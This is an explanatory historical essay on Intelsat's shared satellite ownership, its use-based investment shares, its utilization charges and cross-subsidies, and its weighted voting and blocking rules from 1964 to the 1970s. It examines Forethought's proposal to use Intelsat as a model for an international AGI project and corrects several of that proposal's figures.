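# Intelsat: shared ownership and guaranteed access to satellites, and its use as a model for frontier AI

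## What Intelsat was and why governments created it

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, was the body through which governments jointly owned the first global system of communications satellites. It began in August 1964 as a consortium under American management and lasted until July 2001, when its members transferred the satellites to a private company. Intelsat supplied satellite capacity to national telecommunications operators, not to the public directly, and the operators used it to carry calls, data and television across the oceans. COMSAT (1978), the American company that then managed the system, reported that at the start of 1978 Intelsat had more than 100 member countries and its satellites carried about two-thirds of all transoceanic communications.

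Artificial intelligence has revived interest in this history. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, considers how countries might jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match the best humans at nearly any economically valuable intellectual work. The usual models for such a project are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. The paper adds Intelsat because it was a multilateral project for a technology with mainly commercial uses and great strategic importance. A more concrete Forethought proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, "draws heavily from Intelsat". How useful the precedent is depends on what the members agreed to in 1964 and why the strongest of them agreed to share anything.

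The main dates are these:

- 31 August 1962: President Kennedy signs the Communications Satellite Act.
- 20 August 1964: the founding agreements open for signature in Washington and take effect the same day.
- 6 April 1965: Early Bird, the first Intelsat satellite, lifts off from Cape Kennedy.
- 1969: satellites over the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans complete global coverage.
- 12 February 1973: definitive agreements replace the interim ones.
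- July 2001: privatization.

### Satellites, stations and members

The 1964 treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), placed the space segment, meaning the satellites and the equipment that tracked and controlled them, under common ownership. Members held it in undivided shares, so each country owned a percentage of the whole rather than a particular satellite. The earth stations, the antenna sites that linked each country to the satellites, were nationally owned but needed Intelsat's approval before they could use the satellites. A call from Rome to New York went over the Italian telephone network to an Italian earth station, up to the jointly owned satellite and down to an American station.

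Early Bird and its successors operated in geostationary orbit, about 22,300 miles above the equator. At that height a satellite takes one day to circle the Earth, so it appears motionless from the ground and an antenna can stay pointed at it. A satellite at medium altitude moves across the sky and out of view, so an operator using that orbit needs many satellites, and ground antennas that can track one and then switch to the next. Geostationary orbit was very new in 1964. Syncom 3, which the space-history journal Quest (2025) describes as the first satellite officially in geostationary orbit, launched from Cape Canaveral on 19 August, one day before the agreements opened for signature.

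Membership had two layers. A state that joined the treaty was a Party. Each Party then either signed a second, more commercial document, the Special Agreement, or named a telecommunications operator to sign it. The signer, called the Signatory, provided the money, held the share and had the right to representation on the governing committee. France signed for itself, Britain named its Postmaster General, Japan named the company Kokusai Denshin Denwa, and the United States named COMSAT. The arrangement suited both countries where a government department ran the telephones and countries where a private company did.

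### Why the United States shared a system it could have built

COMSAT, an American company, raised about $196 million from its first share issue in June 1964, according to its tenth-anniversary history. The treaty's negotiators estimated that the whole interim space segment would cost $200 million, so COMSAT had nearly enough cash to pay for it alone before any other country had signed. It had also ordered the Early Bird satellite from Hughes Aircraft that April.

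Rockets and money could put satellites in orbit, but the system also needed ground stations in other countries. Leonard Jaffe, who worked on NASA's early satellites, recalled in an interview for the COMSAT History Project that NASA and AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, went to the Europeans for ground stations when they wanted to test their first satellites. Those experiments first brought the later Intelsat partners together. The United States also needed other countries to agree to reserve radio frequencies for space, and Forethought points out that each nation had one vote in the international body where this was decided.

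So the United States needed some foreign consent, but it did not have to share ownership. The obvious alternative was for COMSAT to own the satellites and rent out channels. Officials weighed this option in the US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for a meeting with the Europeans in Rome. They judged that rental would be simpler to negotiate and would leave the United States with the most control, but they were still ready to discuss joint investment if enough European countries wanted it.

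Their reasons went back to the spring of 1961. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April, and two days later Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The Soviet Union was ahead in human spaceflight, but the United States led in communications satellites, which made a global satellite network an attractive early victory. In his speech of 25 May, best known for the Moon landing, Kennedy also requested $50 million to speed up work on communications satellites, as Kenny Grosselin notes in the *Space Force Journal*.

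The plan included developing countries almost from the start. In his *Letter to the Vice President on the Need for Developing Operational Communications Satellites* (1961), Kennedy asked for a system that would serve the whole world, with particular attention to the Western Hemisphere and newly developing nations. According to Forethought, American officials' underlying aims were to keep these countries from becoming communist, spread American culture in them, and loosen their ties to the former colonial powers.

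AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone traffic originating in the United States, told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in the summer of 1960 that it planned its own global satellite system. It was working on medium-altitude satellites, which were further along in development than geostationary ones and would probably have been the quickest way to provide service across the Atlantic. But they needed much more expensive ground stations, and most of the traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to reach poorer countries. The State Department disliked the prospect of a telephone company negotiating with foreign governments on a matter of geopolitical importance, and the Defense Department wanted the simple, portable ground stations that a geostationary system would allow.

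Taking the choice of orbit away from AT&T kept the geostationary option open but did not select it. In February 1964 American officials still had not chosen between medium-altitude and geostationary satellites. They planned to decide in September 1965, COMSAT was still working on medium-altitude designs, and the treaty left the later satellites "of types to be determined". Forethought presents Intelsat as a case in which a multilateral project steered a technology onto a better path, from medium altitude to geostationary orbit, but that account is too simple.

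### The 1962 Act and the principle of access

Kennedy's administration disagreed about who should own the American part of the system. The Defense Department preferred private ownership, because it feared that legislation would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership for diplomatic reasons, and the Justice Department wanted it because it worried about monopoly. The compromise was a private company that Congress designed and the president partly supervised.

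In the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, the US Congress authorized a for-profit corporation, later named COMSAT, that would not be a government agency. Of its fifteen directors, the president appointed three, the telephone and telegraph carriers elected six and the other shareholders elected six. Congress reserved half of the shares for the carriers, but no carrier could vote for more than three directors. These rules limited AT&T's influence over COMSAT but allowed it to own shares. At the end of 1972, AT&T still held about 2.9 million of COMSAT's 10 million shares.

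Several senators, including Albert Gore, held up the bill for weeks with a filibuster. A former State Department official told the COMSAT History Project that they stopped only when the administration agreed to extra hearings on how the bill would affect foreign policy.

Congress made it national policy to build the system "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries", to extend it worldwide as soon as practicable, and to take care that it served poorer countries as well as rich ones. It also required non-discriminatory access for all authorized users. Within the United States, COMSAT therefore had to treat American carriers alike, under FCC oversight.

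The international version of the principle is slightly older. In December 1961 the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 1721, which the United States had sponsored. Under its fourth part, satellite communications should be available to all nations "as soon as practicable on a global and non-discriminatory basis". General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, but the negotiators of 1964 quoted the phrase in the preamble of their treaty, and in the first article they committed the Parties to cooperate in accordance with the preamble's principles.

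Global coverage with non-discriminatory access was third on the US State Department's list of eight objectives for the Rome meeting. The first was to get a system operating as soon as possible, and the second was to have it "reflect US political and technological leadership".

### A small negotiation outside the UN

The United States had taken its principle from the UN, but within a month of the 1962 Act, according to Forethought, officials had decided to keep both the UN and the developing countries out of the negotiations. They feared that the Soviet Union would use a UN forum to delay the talks. They also wanted votes in proportion to use, which would favour the United States as the largest user of international telephony, and they expected developing countries to insist on one vote per nation. The serious opposition would come from European states with colonial cable and radio networks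 to protect, so the Americans preferred to deal with those states directly.

They did approach the Soviet Union several times in 1963 and got no positive answer. The two sides finally talked in Switzerland in 1964. According to the American diplomat Tubby's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*, the US delegation closed by explaining frankly why the United States was bound to have the main influence in the early years. The Soviet delegates listened and asked few questions.

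The Europeans had meanwhile considered threatening to build a rival system, but they had no rockets able to launch one. Their remaining leverage was to bargain together, and twenty-two governments formed a European Conference on Satellite Communications, which met repeatedly during 1963. COMSAT wanted to deal with countries one at a time and tried to put off a joint meeting. In March 1964 Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, warned in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* that this might be impossible. The Conference had just written to him that its members were "determined to negotiate in common", and a British official had described the political stake for London and Paris as "enormous". The Americans agreed to joint talks but insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

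The bloc also affected what was offered. The Pentagon and COMSAT had suggested sharing the satellites between commercial and American military users. Chayes reported that the Conference considered this a "political non-starter", and that Sweden and Austria had reportedly refused to join any system that reserved half its capacity for the US military.

### Interim terms and a promise to renegotiate

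The United States and the Europeans both expected the American lead to shrink, so a temporary agreement appealed to both. US State Department officials wrote that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years of the system", while the United States had a monopoly on the rockets and the technology. The officials guessed that the Europeans would accept COMSAT as manager for the time being if they were given assurances about the final structure.

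The two sides struck roughly that bargain. COMSAT received 61 per cent of the shares and the job of running the system. The other members received Article IX, which required the governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months of the committee's report. Whatever their form, the permanent arrangements had to protect the money already invested, let all members contribute to general policy, and be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies).

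The promise had a weakness, because the interim agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it, so any delay prolonged the terms that favoured the United States. The conference opened on time, in February 1969, but the new agreements took effect three years after the target of January 1970. They moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself and limited the American vote, as the Europeans had hoped.

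### How many founders?

Published counts of the founding states differ. Via Satellite's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) counts fifteen signatories on 20 August 1964, eleven of them "with legal effect", including Germany, Austria and Switzerland. COMSAT and SNAC's archival database entry, *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*, both refer to eleven original countries.

Tractatenblad (1966), the Dutch government's treaty series, records when each state signed. Eleven signed on 20 August 1964: Australia, Canada, Denmark, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States and the Vatican. Denmark, France, Italy and the Netherlands signed subject to approval at home, so the treaty bound only seven states that day. Germany and Switzerland signed in September and Austria the following February, so Via Satellite has the right total for the first day but several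 wrong names. The treaty lists nineteen prospective founders, with a share for each, and all of them had signed by February 1965, so nineteen is the best count of Intelsat's founders.

No African or Latin American state was among the first signatories, and Japan was the only one from Asia. The treaty stayed open for six months, and 26 more states signed it, including India, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Algeria. Twenty-three of them signed in the last nine days. American officials had expected developing countries to accept terms they had no part in writing, and many did, although those terms limited the combined original shares of all newcomers to 17 per cent.

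## How members paid for the satellites and were charged for using them

Like the founders, the newcomers who shared that 17 per cent paid Intelsat in two ways. As owners they contributed to the cost of building the satellites, and as users they paid for each telephone channel they used. Intelsat then returned part of the user charges to them as owners. The size of this refund depended on how much of the system a country owned, not how much it used, and under the interim agreements a country's share of ownership could come to differ from its share of use.

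### What a quota cost

An annex to the Special Agreement fixed each founder's share, called its quota. In the UK Foreign Office text, the largest quotas were the United States' 61 per cent, Britain's 8.4, France's and West Germany's 6.1 each, and Canada's 3.75. Japan and Switzerland had 2 per cent each and the Vatican had 0.05. On the $200 million estimate, COMSAT's quota cost $122 million, Britain's $16.8 million, Japan's and Switzerland's $4 million each, and the Vatican's $100,000.

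Members paid in instalments. Within four weeks of joining, a Signatory paid its percentage of what COMSAT had spent on the system and what it expected to spend in the six months after August 1964, with interest. The Interim Committee, which governed Intelsat until 1973, called for the rest as bills fell due. Members paid in dollars or a freely convertible currency. Late payments carried 6 per cent interest, and a member that fell three months behind lost its rights until it paid.

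The first payment reimbursed COMSAT for work it had done before anyone else signed. Members also shared the cost of adapting rockets to carry the satellites, but the agreement excluded the much larger cost of developing the rockets themselves.

If the satellites cost more than $200 million, the Committee could ask for additional contributions, but no Signatory had to make them. Other members could pay the share that a member declined, which raised their quotas and lowered that member's. If contributions were going to exceed $300 million, a special conference of all the Signatories had to meet before the Committee could decide. A small country therefore knew when it signed the most it could be required to pay towards building the system. New members reduced everyone's quota in proportion. If they took up their full 17 per cent, a founder's 2 per cent became 1.66 per cent, or about $3.3 million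 of the original $200 million estimate.

### From costs to a price

Under Article 9 of the Special Agreement, the Interim Committee chose a unit of satellite use and set a utilization charge for it. The charge had to cover three items:

- amortization, the part of the satellites' cost that Intelsat wrote off each year as they aged;
- compensation for the use of capital, a return to members on the money they had invested;
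- operating, maintenance and administration costs, including COMSAT's expenses and fee as manager.

The Committee added these three items and divided the total by the number of units it expected customers to use. If the items came to $30 million and it expected customers to use 1,500 units, each unit cost $20,000 a year.

COMSAT collected the charges every quarter. It credited the first two items to the members in proportion to their quotas and spent the third on running the system. If money was left over after operating costs and reserves, the members shared it by quota, and they covered any deficit the same way. A member could keep the capital part of its own charges and set it against the credit it was due, so that it didn't have to pay money only to get it back.

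### When a member owns more than it uses

Let K be the capital part of a year's charges (amortization plus compensation) and O the operating part. A member responsible for a fraction u of all use pays u(K + O). If it owns a fraction q of the system, it gets back qK. Its net payment is therefore:

u(K + O) − qK = uO + (u − q)K

When q equals u, the last term is zero and the member pays only uO, its share of the running costs. It has already contributed its share of the capital, and the refund repays that capital in instalments, with a return.

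Parthasarathy, Intelsat's operations manager, reported in *Commercial Satellite Communications* (1976) that Intelsat had revenue of $117.7 million and operating expenses of $22.8 million in 1975. That left $94.9 million for K, made up of $42.2 million of depreciation and $52.7 million of compensation. The table applies the formula to these figures, assuming for simplicity that all the revenue came from members.

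| Member's position | Pays in charges | Receives as owner | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 2%, owns 2% | $2,354,000 | $1,898,000 | Pays $456,000 |
| Uses 2%, owns 4% | $2,354,000 | $3,796,000 | Receives $1,442,000 |
| Uses 4%, owns 2% | $4,708,000 | $1,898,000 | Pays $2,810,000 |

The member that owned 4 per cent and used 2 per cent ended the year with more cash than it started with, but its gain was smaller than that increase. Members had $354.2 million of capital in the system, so a 4 per cent owner had invested about $14.2 million, against $7.1 million for a 2 per cent owner. Of the extra $1.9 million the 4 per cent owner received, about $840,000 was repayment of its own capital. The remaining $1.05 million or so was a return of nearly 15 per cent on the additional $7.1 million. The member made a profit of roughly $490,000 a year on the extra share if it could borrow at 8 per cent,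 but no profit if borrowing cost it 15 per cent.

Members whose shares of ownership and use differed also had opposing interests in what Intelsat charged. Suppose Intelsat raised its total charges by $10 million a year to pay its owners a higher return. A member with 2 per cent of both ownership and use would pay $200,000 more and get $200,000 back. A member with 4 per cent of ownership and 2 per cent of use would gain $200,000, and one with 2 per cent of ownership and 4 per cent of use would lose the same amount.

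Under the interim agreements, the United States was the member most likely to own more of the system than it used. Quotas fell as new members joined, but they were not adjusted to match traffic. Snow reported in *Competition by Private Carriers in International Commercial Satellite Traffic* that American use fell from over half of the system in the early years to less than a quarter by the mid-1980s. If COMSAT had kept a quota near 61 per cent, it would have collected much of the capital charges that other countries paid. It would also have had a motive to keep those charges high and, because votes depended on ownership shares, more votes than any other member.

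### The annual reset

The permanent arrangements of 1973 tied ownership to use by setting each Signatory's investment share in Intelsat equal to its percentage of all Signatories' use of the satellites. The arrangements again consisted of a treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), and a commercial document, the Operating Agreement, which replaced the Special Agreement. Intelsat became a legal person and owned the satellites itself.

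Intelsat measured a Signatory's use by its average daily bill, which was the charges it owed for the previous six months divided by the number of days they covered. A Signatory that owed $6,000 a day when all Signatories together owed $300,000 a day had a 2 per cent share. Intelsat ignored use that had lasted less than 90 days. It recalculated the shares every 1 March and whenever a Signatory joined or left. A country that had just begun using the satellites through its own earth station could also request a recalculation.

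Every member had to hold a share of at least 0.05 per cent, even if it did not use the satellites. Based on Intelsat's capital in 1975, that minimum share was worth about $177,000.

When shares changed, members had to buy and sell parts of the system among themselves at a price set under Article 7 of the Operating Agreement. The price was based on the original cost of Intelsat's assets, minus the amount already written off and Intelsat's debts. If Intelsat had paid its members less compensation than the agreed rate, it added the shortfall, so that a member giving up part of its share did not lose the return it was owed. If it had paid too much, it deducted the excess. Based on Intelsat's capital in 1975, one percentage point was worth about $3.5 million. A Signatory whose use had grown from 2 to 3 per cent paid roughly that sum, which Intelsat passed on to the members whose shares had shrunk.

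This was generous to countries that joined late or whose use grew quickly. An investor who buys into a successful company normally pays extra for its established business and prospects. Intelsat's members paid only the depreciated cost of the equipment, even though the system's riskiest years were over and it was earning good returns. The United States was usually a seller, since its share of use was falling.

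Snow concluded that matching investment to use made the level of the charge "technically irrelevant". Investors usually want high prices and customers want low ones, but a member that was equally an investor and a customer had no reason to prefer either. But the match was never perfect. Shares reflected use over the previous six months, so a member whose use was growing fast always owned slightly too little. A Signatory whose share was due to rise could also ask to keep its old one if others were willing to take up the difference. Countries outside Intelsat could use the satellites but owned none of the system, so they paid the capital part of the charge and got none of it back.

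The new agreement also limited how much capital members could have at stake. Their contributions, minus what Intelsat had repaid, plus Intelsat's outstanding capital commitments, could not exceed $500 million. The Board of Governors, which replaced the Interim Committee, could exceed the limit by up to 10 per cent on its own. Any larger increase needed approval from the Meeting of Signatories, in which every Signatory took part. Parthasarathy expected Intelsat to need about $110 million of capital a year in the late 1970s. A member with a 2 per cent share would have to contribute $2.2 million a year and, at the 1975 rate, would get back about $840,000 of its earlier capital.

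### What a circuit cost, 1965 to 1997

Parthasarathy gave the annual charge for a telephone channel as $32,000 in 1965 and $8,280 in 1976. Johnson (1988) gave later prices in *The Future of INTELSAT in a Competitive Environment*, a RAND Corporation study for the US State Department. These were monthly prices for a half-circuit, the link between one country's earth station and the satellite. The operators at the two ends of a call each paid for their own half. The price list *Sample Tariff Comparison for Major Services* compares Intelsat's charges of May 1997 with COMSAT's.

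| Year | Charge per year | Type of channel | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $32,000 | Analogue telephone | Parthasarathy |
| 1976 | $8,280 | Analogue telephone | Parthasarathy |
| 1981 | $4,680 | Analogue telephone | Johnson |
| 1987 | $4,440 | Analogue telephone, five-year contract | Johnson |
| 1997 | $2,880 to $3,540 | Digital, 64 kilobits a second, fifteen-year to five-year contract | *Sample Tariff Comparison for Major Services* |

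Most of the fall in the charge came before 1981. Pelton's *INTELSAT*, written in the mid-1980s, counted twelve reductions since 1965 and put the charge, after inflation, at almost one-twentieth of its original level. Pelton worked for Intelsat and was defending it against its critics, but the published prices support his figure. Before adjusting for inflation, the charge had fallen to about one-seventh of its original level, and general prices had roughly tripled.

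The charge fell mainly because the satellites' capacity grew. Early Bird could carry 240 telephone calls at once, and by the late 1970s a single satellite could carry 6,000, according to COMSAT. Pelton estimated that the cost of capacity in orbit had fallen almost a hundredfold, much more than the charge had. The charge fell less partly because Intelsat had to recover its costs from the channels that customers rented. It also kept a spare satellite of each type in orbit over each ocean region, and those spares earned little.

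The 1997 price is for a digital channel, which could carry several conversations with the right equipment, so the cost per conversation fell further than the prices in the table did. Johnson gave the example of a digital half-circuit at $450 a month that replaced four analogue ones costing a total of $1,480. By 1997 the digital price had fallen to $295 on a five-year contract.

Callers received only part of these savings because the satellite was a small part of what they paid for. Johnson estimated that in 1987 the two half-circuits together cost about 12 cents per minute of conversation, assuming a circuit was busy 15 per cent of the time. American carriers earned an average of $1.16 a minute on outgoing international calls. Each country decided what to do with the difference. Parthasarathy observed that some passed the savings on to customers, while others used profits from international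 calls for other social purposes or to improve their networks.

### The return on members' capital

The Operating Agreement required the Board to set a rate of return as close as possible to the cost of money in world markets, after an allowance for risk. Members were not guaranteed this return. Intelsat first used its revenue to pay operating costs, then to maintain its operating funds, repay capital to its members and settle with any that had left. It paid members' compensation from whatever remained.

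In the mid-1970s Intelsat's target was a return of 14 per cent a year. According to Parthasarathy, the cumulative return since Intelsat began was only 3.7 per cent in 1969, but it reached 14.3 per cent in 1972 and 15.3 per cent in 1975. *Towards Competition in International Satellite Services*, a Clinton White House paper, put the cumulative return for 1973 to 1991 at 15.9 per cent. In July 1994 Intelsat raised its target to 20 per cent. That target is hard to reconcile with a rule based on the cost of money, since Intelsat's owners were mostly national telephone monopolies that were also its main customers.

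The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compared these "handsome" returns to those of other monopolies. Pelton objected to this description because Intelsat was a non-profit cooperative that kept cutting its prices. His objection had some merit for the Signatories, since most of the return was their own money coming back to them. The White House economists likewise described the charge as "what amounts to an internal transaction".

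But a Signatory could recover the full utilization charge from its telephone customers and keep the return that Intelsat paid it as an investor. A high charge could therefore benefit a Signatory even when its shares of use and ownership were equal. Many Signatories also made a profit on resale, so the White House paper concluded that their total return was probably higher than 15.9 per cent.

COMSAT's prices for reselling satellite capacity to American carriers give some idea of the possible margin. For the basic digital voice channel on a five-year contract, Intelsat charged $295 a month and COMSAT charged $1,000. For COMSAT's largest customers on fifteen-year contracts, the prices were $240 and $330. Part of the difference covered COMSAT's own costs, and its voice prices dated from 1993, while Intelsat's dated from 1997. Even so, a low charge from Intelsat did not guarantee a low price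 for later buyers.

### Did busy routes pay for thin ones?

The 1971 treaty required Intelsat to charge every applicant the same rate for the same type of use. According to Johnson, Intelsat pooled its costs worldwide and divided them by the number of circuits it expected to be active, so a given type of circuit cost the same over the Indian Ocean as over the Atlantic. Prices varied with the kind of service and the size of the earth station.

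A uniform price could move money between regions. Suppose Intelsat has one satellite over each of two oceans, and each costs $20 million a year. Customers rent 10,000 circuits on the first and 2,500 on the second, so the average costs are $2,000 and $8,000 a circuit. The uniform price that covers both satellites is $3,200. Users of the busy satellite then pay $12 million more than it costs, which covers the loss on the quiet one. Matching ownership to use does not undo the transfer, because a country on the busy route still pays its percentage of the pooled costs.

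In practice, the Atlantic region subsidized the Pacific and, to a greater extent, the Indian Ocean, at least for a time, according to preliminary Intelsat cost studies from the 1970s that Snow cited. He saw this as an unusually successful form of development aid, since most of the countries that benefited were poor. But he gave no dollar figure, and he complained that reliable and accessible cost studies hardly existed. He also pointed out that a competitor could serve only the Atlantic and undercut Intelsat's average price.

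The White House economists doubted that the subsidy was worth defending. They thought its cash value was probably small, and that rich countries could help more efficiently by giving poor countries money directly. They argued that most poor countries would consider an international connection worth paying for even without the subsidy. They also questioned whether busy routes were still subsidizing thin ones, although, like Snow, they had no measurements.

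Johnson had found one service in which the subsidy might flow the other way. When an undersea cable broke, operators could move their traffic to Intelsat until it was repaired. In 1987 they paid an average of about $572 a month per half-circuit, close to the ordinary monthly price of a digital one. But they paid only for the days when they used the service, while Intelsat had to keep satellite capacity in reserve. The service mainly benefited places with cables, such as New York and London. Nairobi relied almost entirely on satellites, so Kenya may have been helping to pay for a backup service it hardly needed. Johnson presented this as a possibility to investigate, and the service brought in less than 2 per cent of Intelsat's revenue.

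Poorer countries also benefited from an exception to average-cost pricing. In the early 1970s Intelsat had a lot of unused capacity and began to lease it cheaply for communications within a single country, on condition that it could take the capacity back if it needed to. Intelsat could price these leases differently because they were a separate type of service. By the mid-1980s, according to Snow, 31 countries had them, most of them European or developing countries.

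The subsidy from Intelsat's uniform charge, whatever its size, applied only to the satellites. Snow cited an estimate from Intelsat's management that satellites made up about 10 per cent of the total cost of satellite communication, and earth stations and ground lines made up the rest. Each country paid for its own earth stations and ground lines, regardless of how many calls its antenna carried, though international lenders financed many of the earth stations.

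## How votes were weighted and who could block a decision

A member's share of the satellites determined how many votes it had on the committee that ran them. Until 1973 this was the Interim Committee, where the United States could block any important decision by itself. From 1973 it was the Board of Governors, where the United States needed the support of at least three other governors to block anything. The 1973 arrangements also created two bodies in which every member had one vote, regardless of its share.

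### Votes on the Interim Committee

Each Signatory had as many votes as percentage points in its quota. The negotiators had based the quotas mainly on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic in 1968. According to Forethought, they also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. In an October 1967 proposal, preserved in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, the United States admitted that the forecasts were "preliminary and incomplete". Among other things, they could not properly account for places where satellites would bring modern communications for the first time.

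Under the quotas printed in the UK Foreign Office text, the United States had 61 of the 100 votes. The fifteen European founders, including the Vatican, had 30.5 between them. The other three founders, Canada, Australia and Japan, were the counterweight to Europe and had 3.75, 2.75 and 2 votes, or 8.5 together.

A Signatory needed a quota of at least 1.5 per cent for a seat of its own, and nine founders qualified. Smaller investors could share a seat if their quotas added up to 1.5 per cent. Sweden, Denmark and Norway together reached exactly that figure, as did Spain and Portugal. A member or group kept its seat even if new members pushed its quota below the minimum.

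The treaty required the Committee to try for unanimity. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters, so COMSAT, voting for the United States, could pass or defeat an ordinary proposal alone. Ordinary matters included some important ones, such as whether to approve or reject a particular earth station, although setting general standards for earth stations required a special majority.

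The other members' only formal protection on ordinary matters was the quorum. A meeting was valid only if the representatives present together held at least 8.5 votes more than the largest voter, which meant 69.5 votes in 1964. The Europeans could not block a meeting even if they all stayed away, because the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 69.5 votes.

### Who could block in 1964

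The treaty listed fourteen matters on which COMSAT's majority was not enough. They included the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, the utilization charge, the quotas of new members and COMSAT's pay as manager. Decisions on these matters needed support from representatives whose combined votes exceeded the largest single vote by at least 12.5.

The United States had the largest vote, 61, so a listed decision needed 73.5 votes. The other members had only 39 votes together, so they could not pass a listed decision without the United States. But the United States also needed 12.5 of their votes. Other members with more than 26.5 votes between them could therefore block a listed decision, either by opposing it or by abstaining, because only votes in favour counted.

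A united Europe had 30.5 votes, four more than it needed to block a decision. It could still block without Italy, which had 2.2 votes, but not if it also lost Switzerland, which had 2. Losing any one of Britain, France or West Germany would also have left it unable to block. Those three had only 20.6 votes between them, so they needed smaller countries to block with them. The rule rewarded the Europeans for continuing to act together, as they had in the negotiations.

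On four of the fourteen matters, blocking a decision became harder if the Committee had not reached one within sixty days. The extra votes required then fell from 12.5 to 8.5, which lowered the threshold to 69.5 votes, the total held by the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The four matters were the type of satellite for the first global system, and the budget categories, contracts and launches for Early Bird and that system.

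If COMSAT had proposed geostationary satellites for the global system and every European member had objected, the support of Canada, Australia and Japan would have given the proposal 69.5 votes. That was too few to pass at first, but enough sixty days later. COMSAT needed all three countries. If Japan had sided with Europe, the proposal would have had 67.5 votes and failed under both rules.

The sixty-day rule covered only those four matters, and only for the satellites planned up to the first global system. The lower threshold never applied to the utilization charge, COMSAT's pay, the terms for new members or later generations of satellites, so a bloc with enough votes could block decisions on these indefinitely. Forethought's conclusion that the rule prevented the Europeans from blocking anything permanently is therefore true only of the matters the rule covered.

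### How new members changed the arithmetic

New members reduced every existing quota, but the thresholds of 12.5 and 8.5 stayed the same. Newcomers could hold at most 17 per cent in total, so the founders could expect to keep at least 83 per cent of their original quotas. For the United States, that was 0.83 × 61, or about 50.6 per cent. It would therefore keep its majority on ordinary matters however many countries joined, as long as COMSAT kept paying its share of any additional costs.

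Forethought, which offers these voting rules as a possible model for an AI project, gives the original American share as 60.1 per cent and its guaranteed minimum as 50.5. But the minimum was 83 per cent of the original share, which would be 49.9. The treaty's annex gives a starting quota of 61, which produces a minimum of about 50.6, close to Forethought's figure. The (small) error matters because a country with 50.6 per cent cannot lose a vote on an ordinary matter, while one with 49.9 can.

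The table compares the position at the start with the position if newcomers took up their full 17 per cent.

| | No new members | New members hold 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | 0 | 17 |
| Needed for a listed decision | 73.5 | 63.1 |
| Needed after sixty days, on four matters | 69.5 | 59.1 |

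In the second column, the European founders can no longer block a listed decision by themselves, because they have 25.3 votes and would need more than 36.9. The United States could reach the required 63.1 with the newcomers' votes alone. The Europeans' block was at risk much sooner, once newcomers held about 4.4 per cent. At that point the newcomers, Canada, Australia and Japan together had 12.5 votes, enough for the United States to pass a listed decision without Europe.

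This was only a risk, because the newcomers could not vote without a seat and would also have had to agree with the United States. Most were small investors who needed partners to reach the 1.5 per cent required for a seat, and the United States acknowledged in its 1967 proposal that a number of small investors still had no seat. Their unused votes made the threshold harder to reach, which favoured whoever wanted to block a decision. Still, the Europeans had a reason to care who joined and on what terms. New members' quotas were a listed matter, so at the beginning a united Europe could have refused to approve them.

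### The American plan of 1967

The interim rules were due to be replaced, and in October 1967 the United States proposed its own scheme. Each member's share of the votes on a new governing body would be proportional to its actual use of the satellites, capped at 50 per cent. All substantive decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. There would also be an annual assembly, whose decisions would need the support of a majority of members who together held at least two-thirds of the investment shares.

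Under the 50 per cent limit, the United States would have given up the power to settle ordinary matters alone, but it would have kept its veto in both bodies until its share of use fell below one-third. Under a two-thirds rule, any member with more than a third of the votes can block a decision alone.

The 1971 treaty could take effect only with the consent of two-thirds of the existing members, and those members had to hold at least two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so it could block any new treaty and prolong the interim rules. This gave it a strong bargaining position, but after two years of formal negotiation it signed a treaty that took away its veto.

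### Votes on the Board of Governors

Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, a governor's votes again depended on the investment share of the Signatory or group that the governor represented. However, only the part of the share that came from international traffic, or from domestic traffic across the high seas, foreign territory or exceptional natural barriers, carried votes. If a country leased satellite capacity for ordinary calls between its own cities, it had to own more of Intelsat but gained no extra votes.

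No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the total vote. The treaty divided any excess equally among the other governors, so the smallest investors gained the most relative to their size.

The Board also had to seek unanimity first. If it failed, it could pass a substantive decision in either of two ways:

- at least four governors voted in favour, and they had at least two-thirds of all the votes;
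- all the governors except three, or more, voted in favour, regardless of their votes.

The second route removed the American veto. The 40 per cent cap alone could not have done so, because 40 per cent is more than a third. With only the first route, the United States could have blocked any substantive decision while its share of the vote stayed above one-third, as it could have under its own 1967 plan.

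In a hypothetical Board of twenty governors, the United States starts with a 49.5 per cent share. The cap lowers this to 40 per cent, and the other nineteen governors split the 9.5 points equally, gaining half a point each.

| Governor | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 49.5 | 40 |
| Second-largest | 11.5 | 12 |
| Third and fourth, each | 5.5 | 6 |
| Sixteen smaller governors, each | 1.75 | 2.25 |

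A proposal now needs either 66.7 votes from at least four governors or the support of seventeen governors. If the United States opposes a proposal and the other nineteen governors support it, it has only 60 votes but passes because more than seventeen governors are in favour. The next table gives the results for other combinations.

| In favour | Governors | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the United States and two smaller governors | 17 | 55.5 | Passes |
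| All except the United States and three smaller governors | 16 | 53.25 | Fails |
| The United States and the next three largest | 4 | 64 | Fails |
| The same four and two smaller governors | 6 | 68.5 | Passes |
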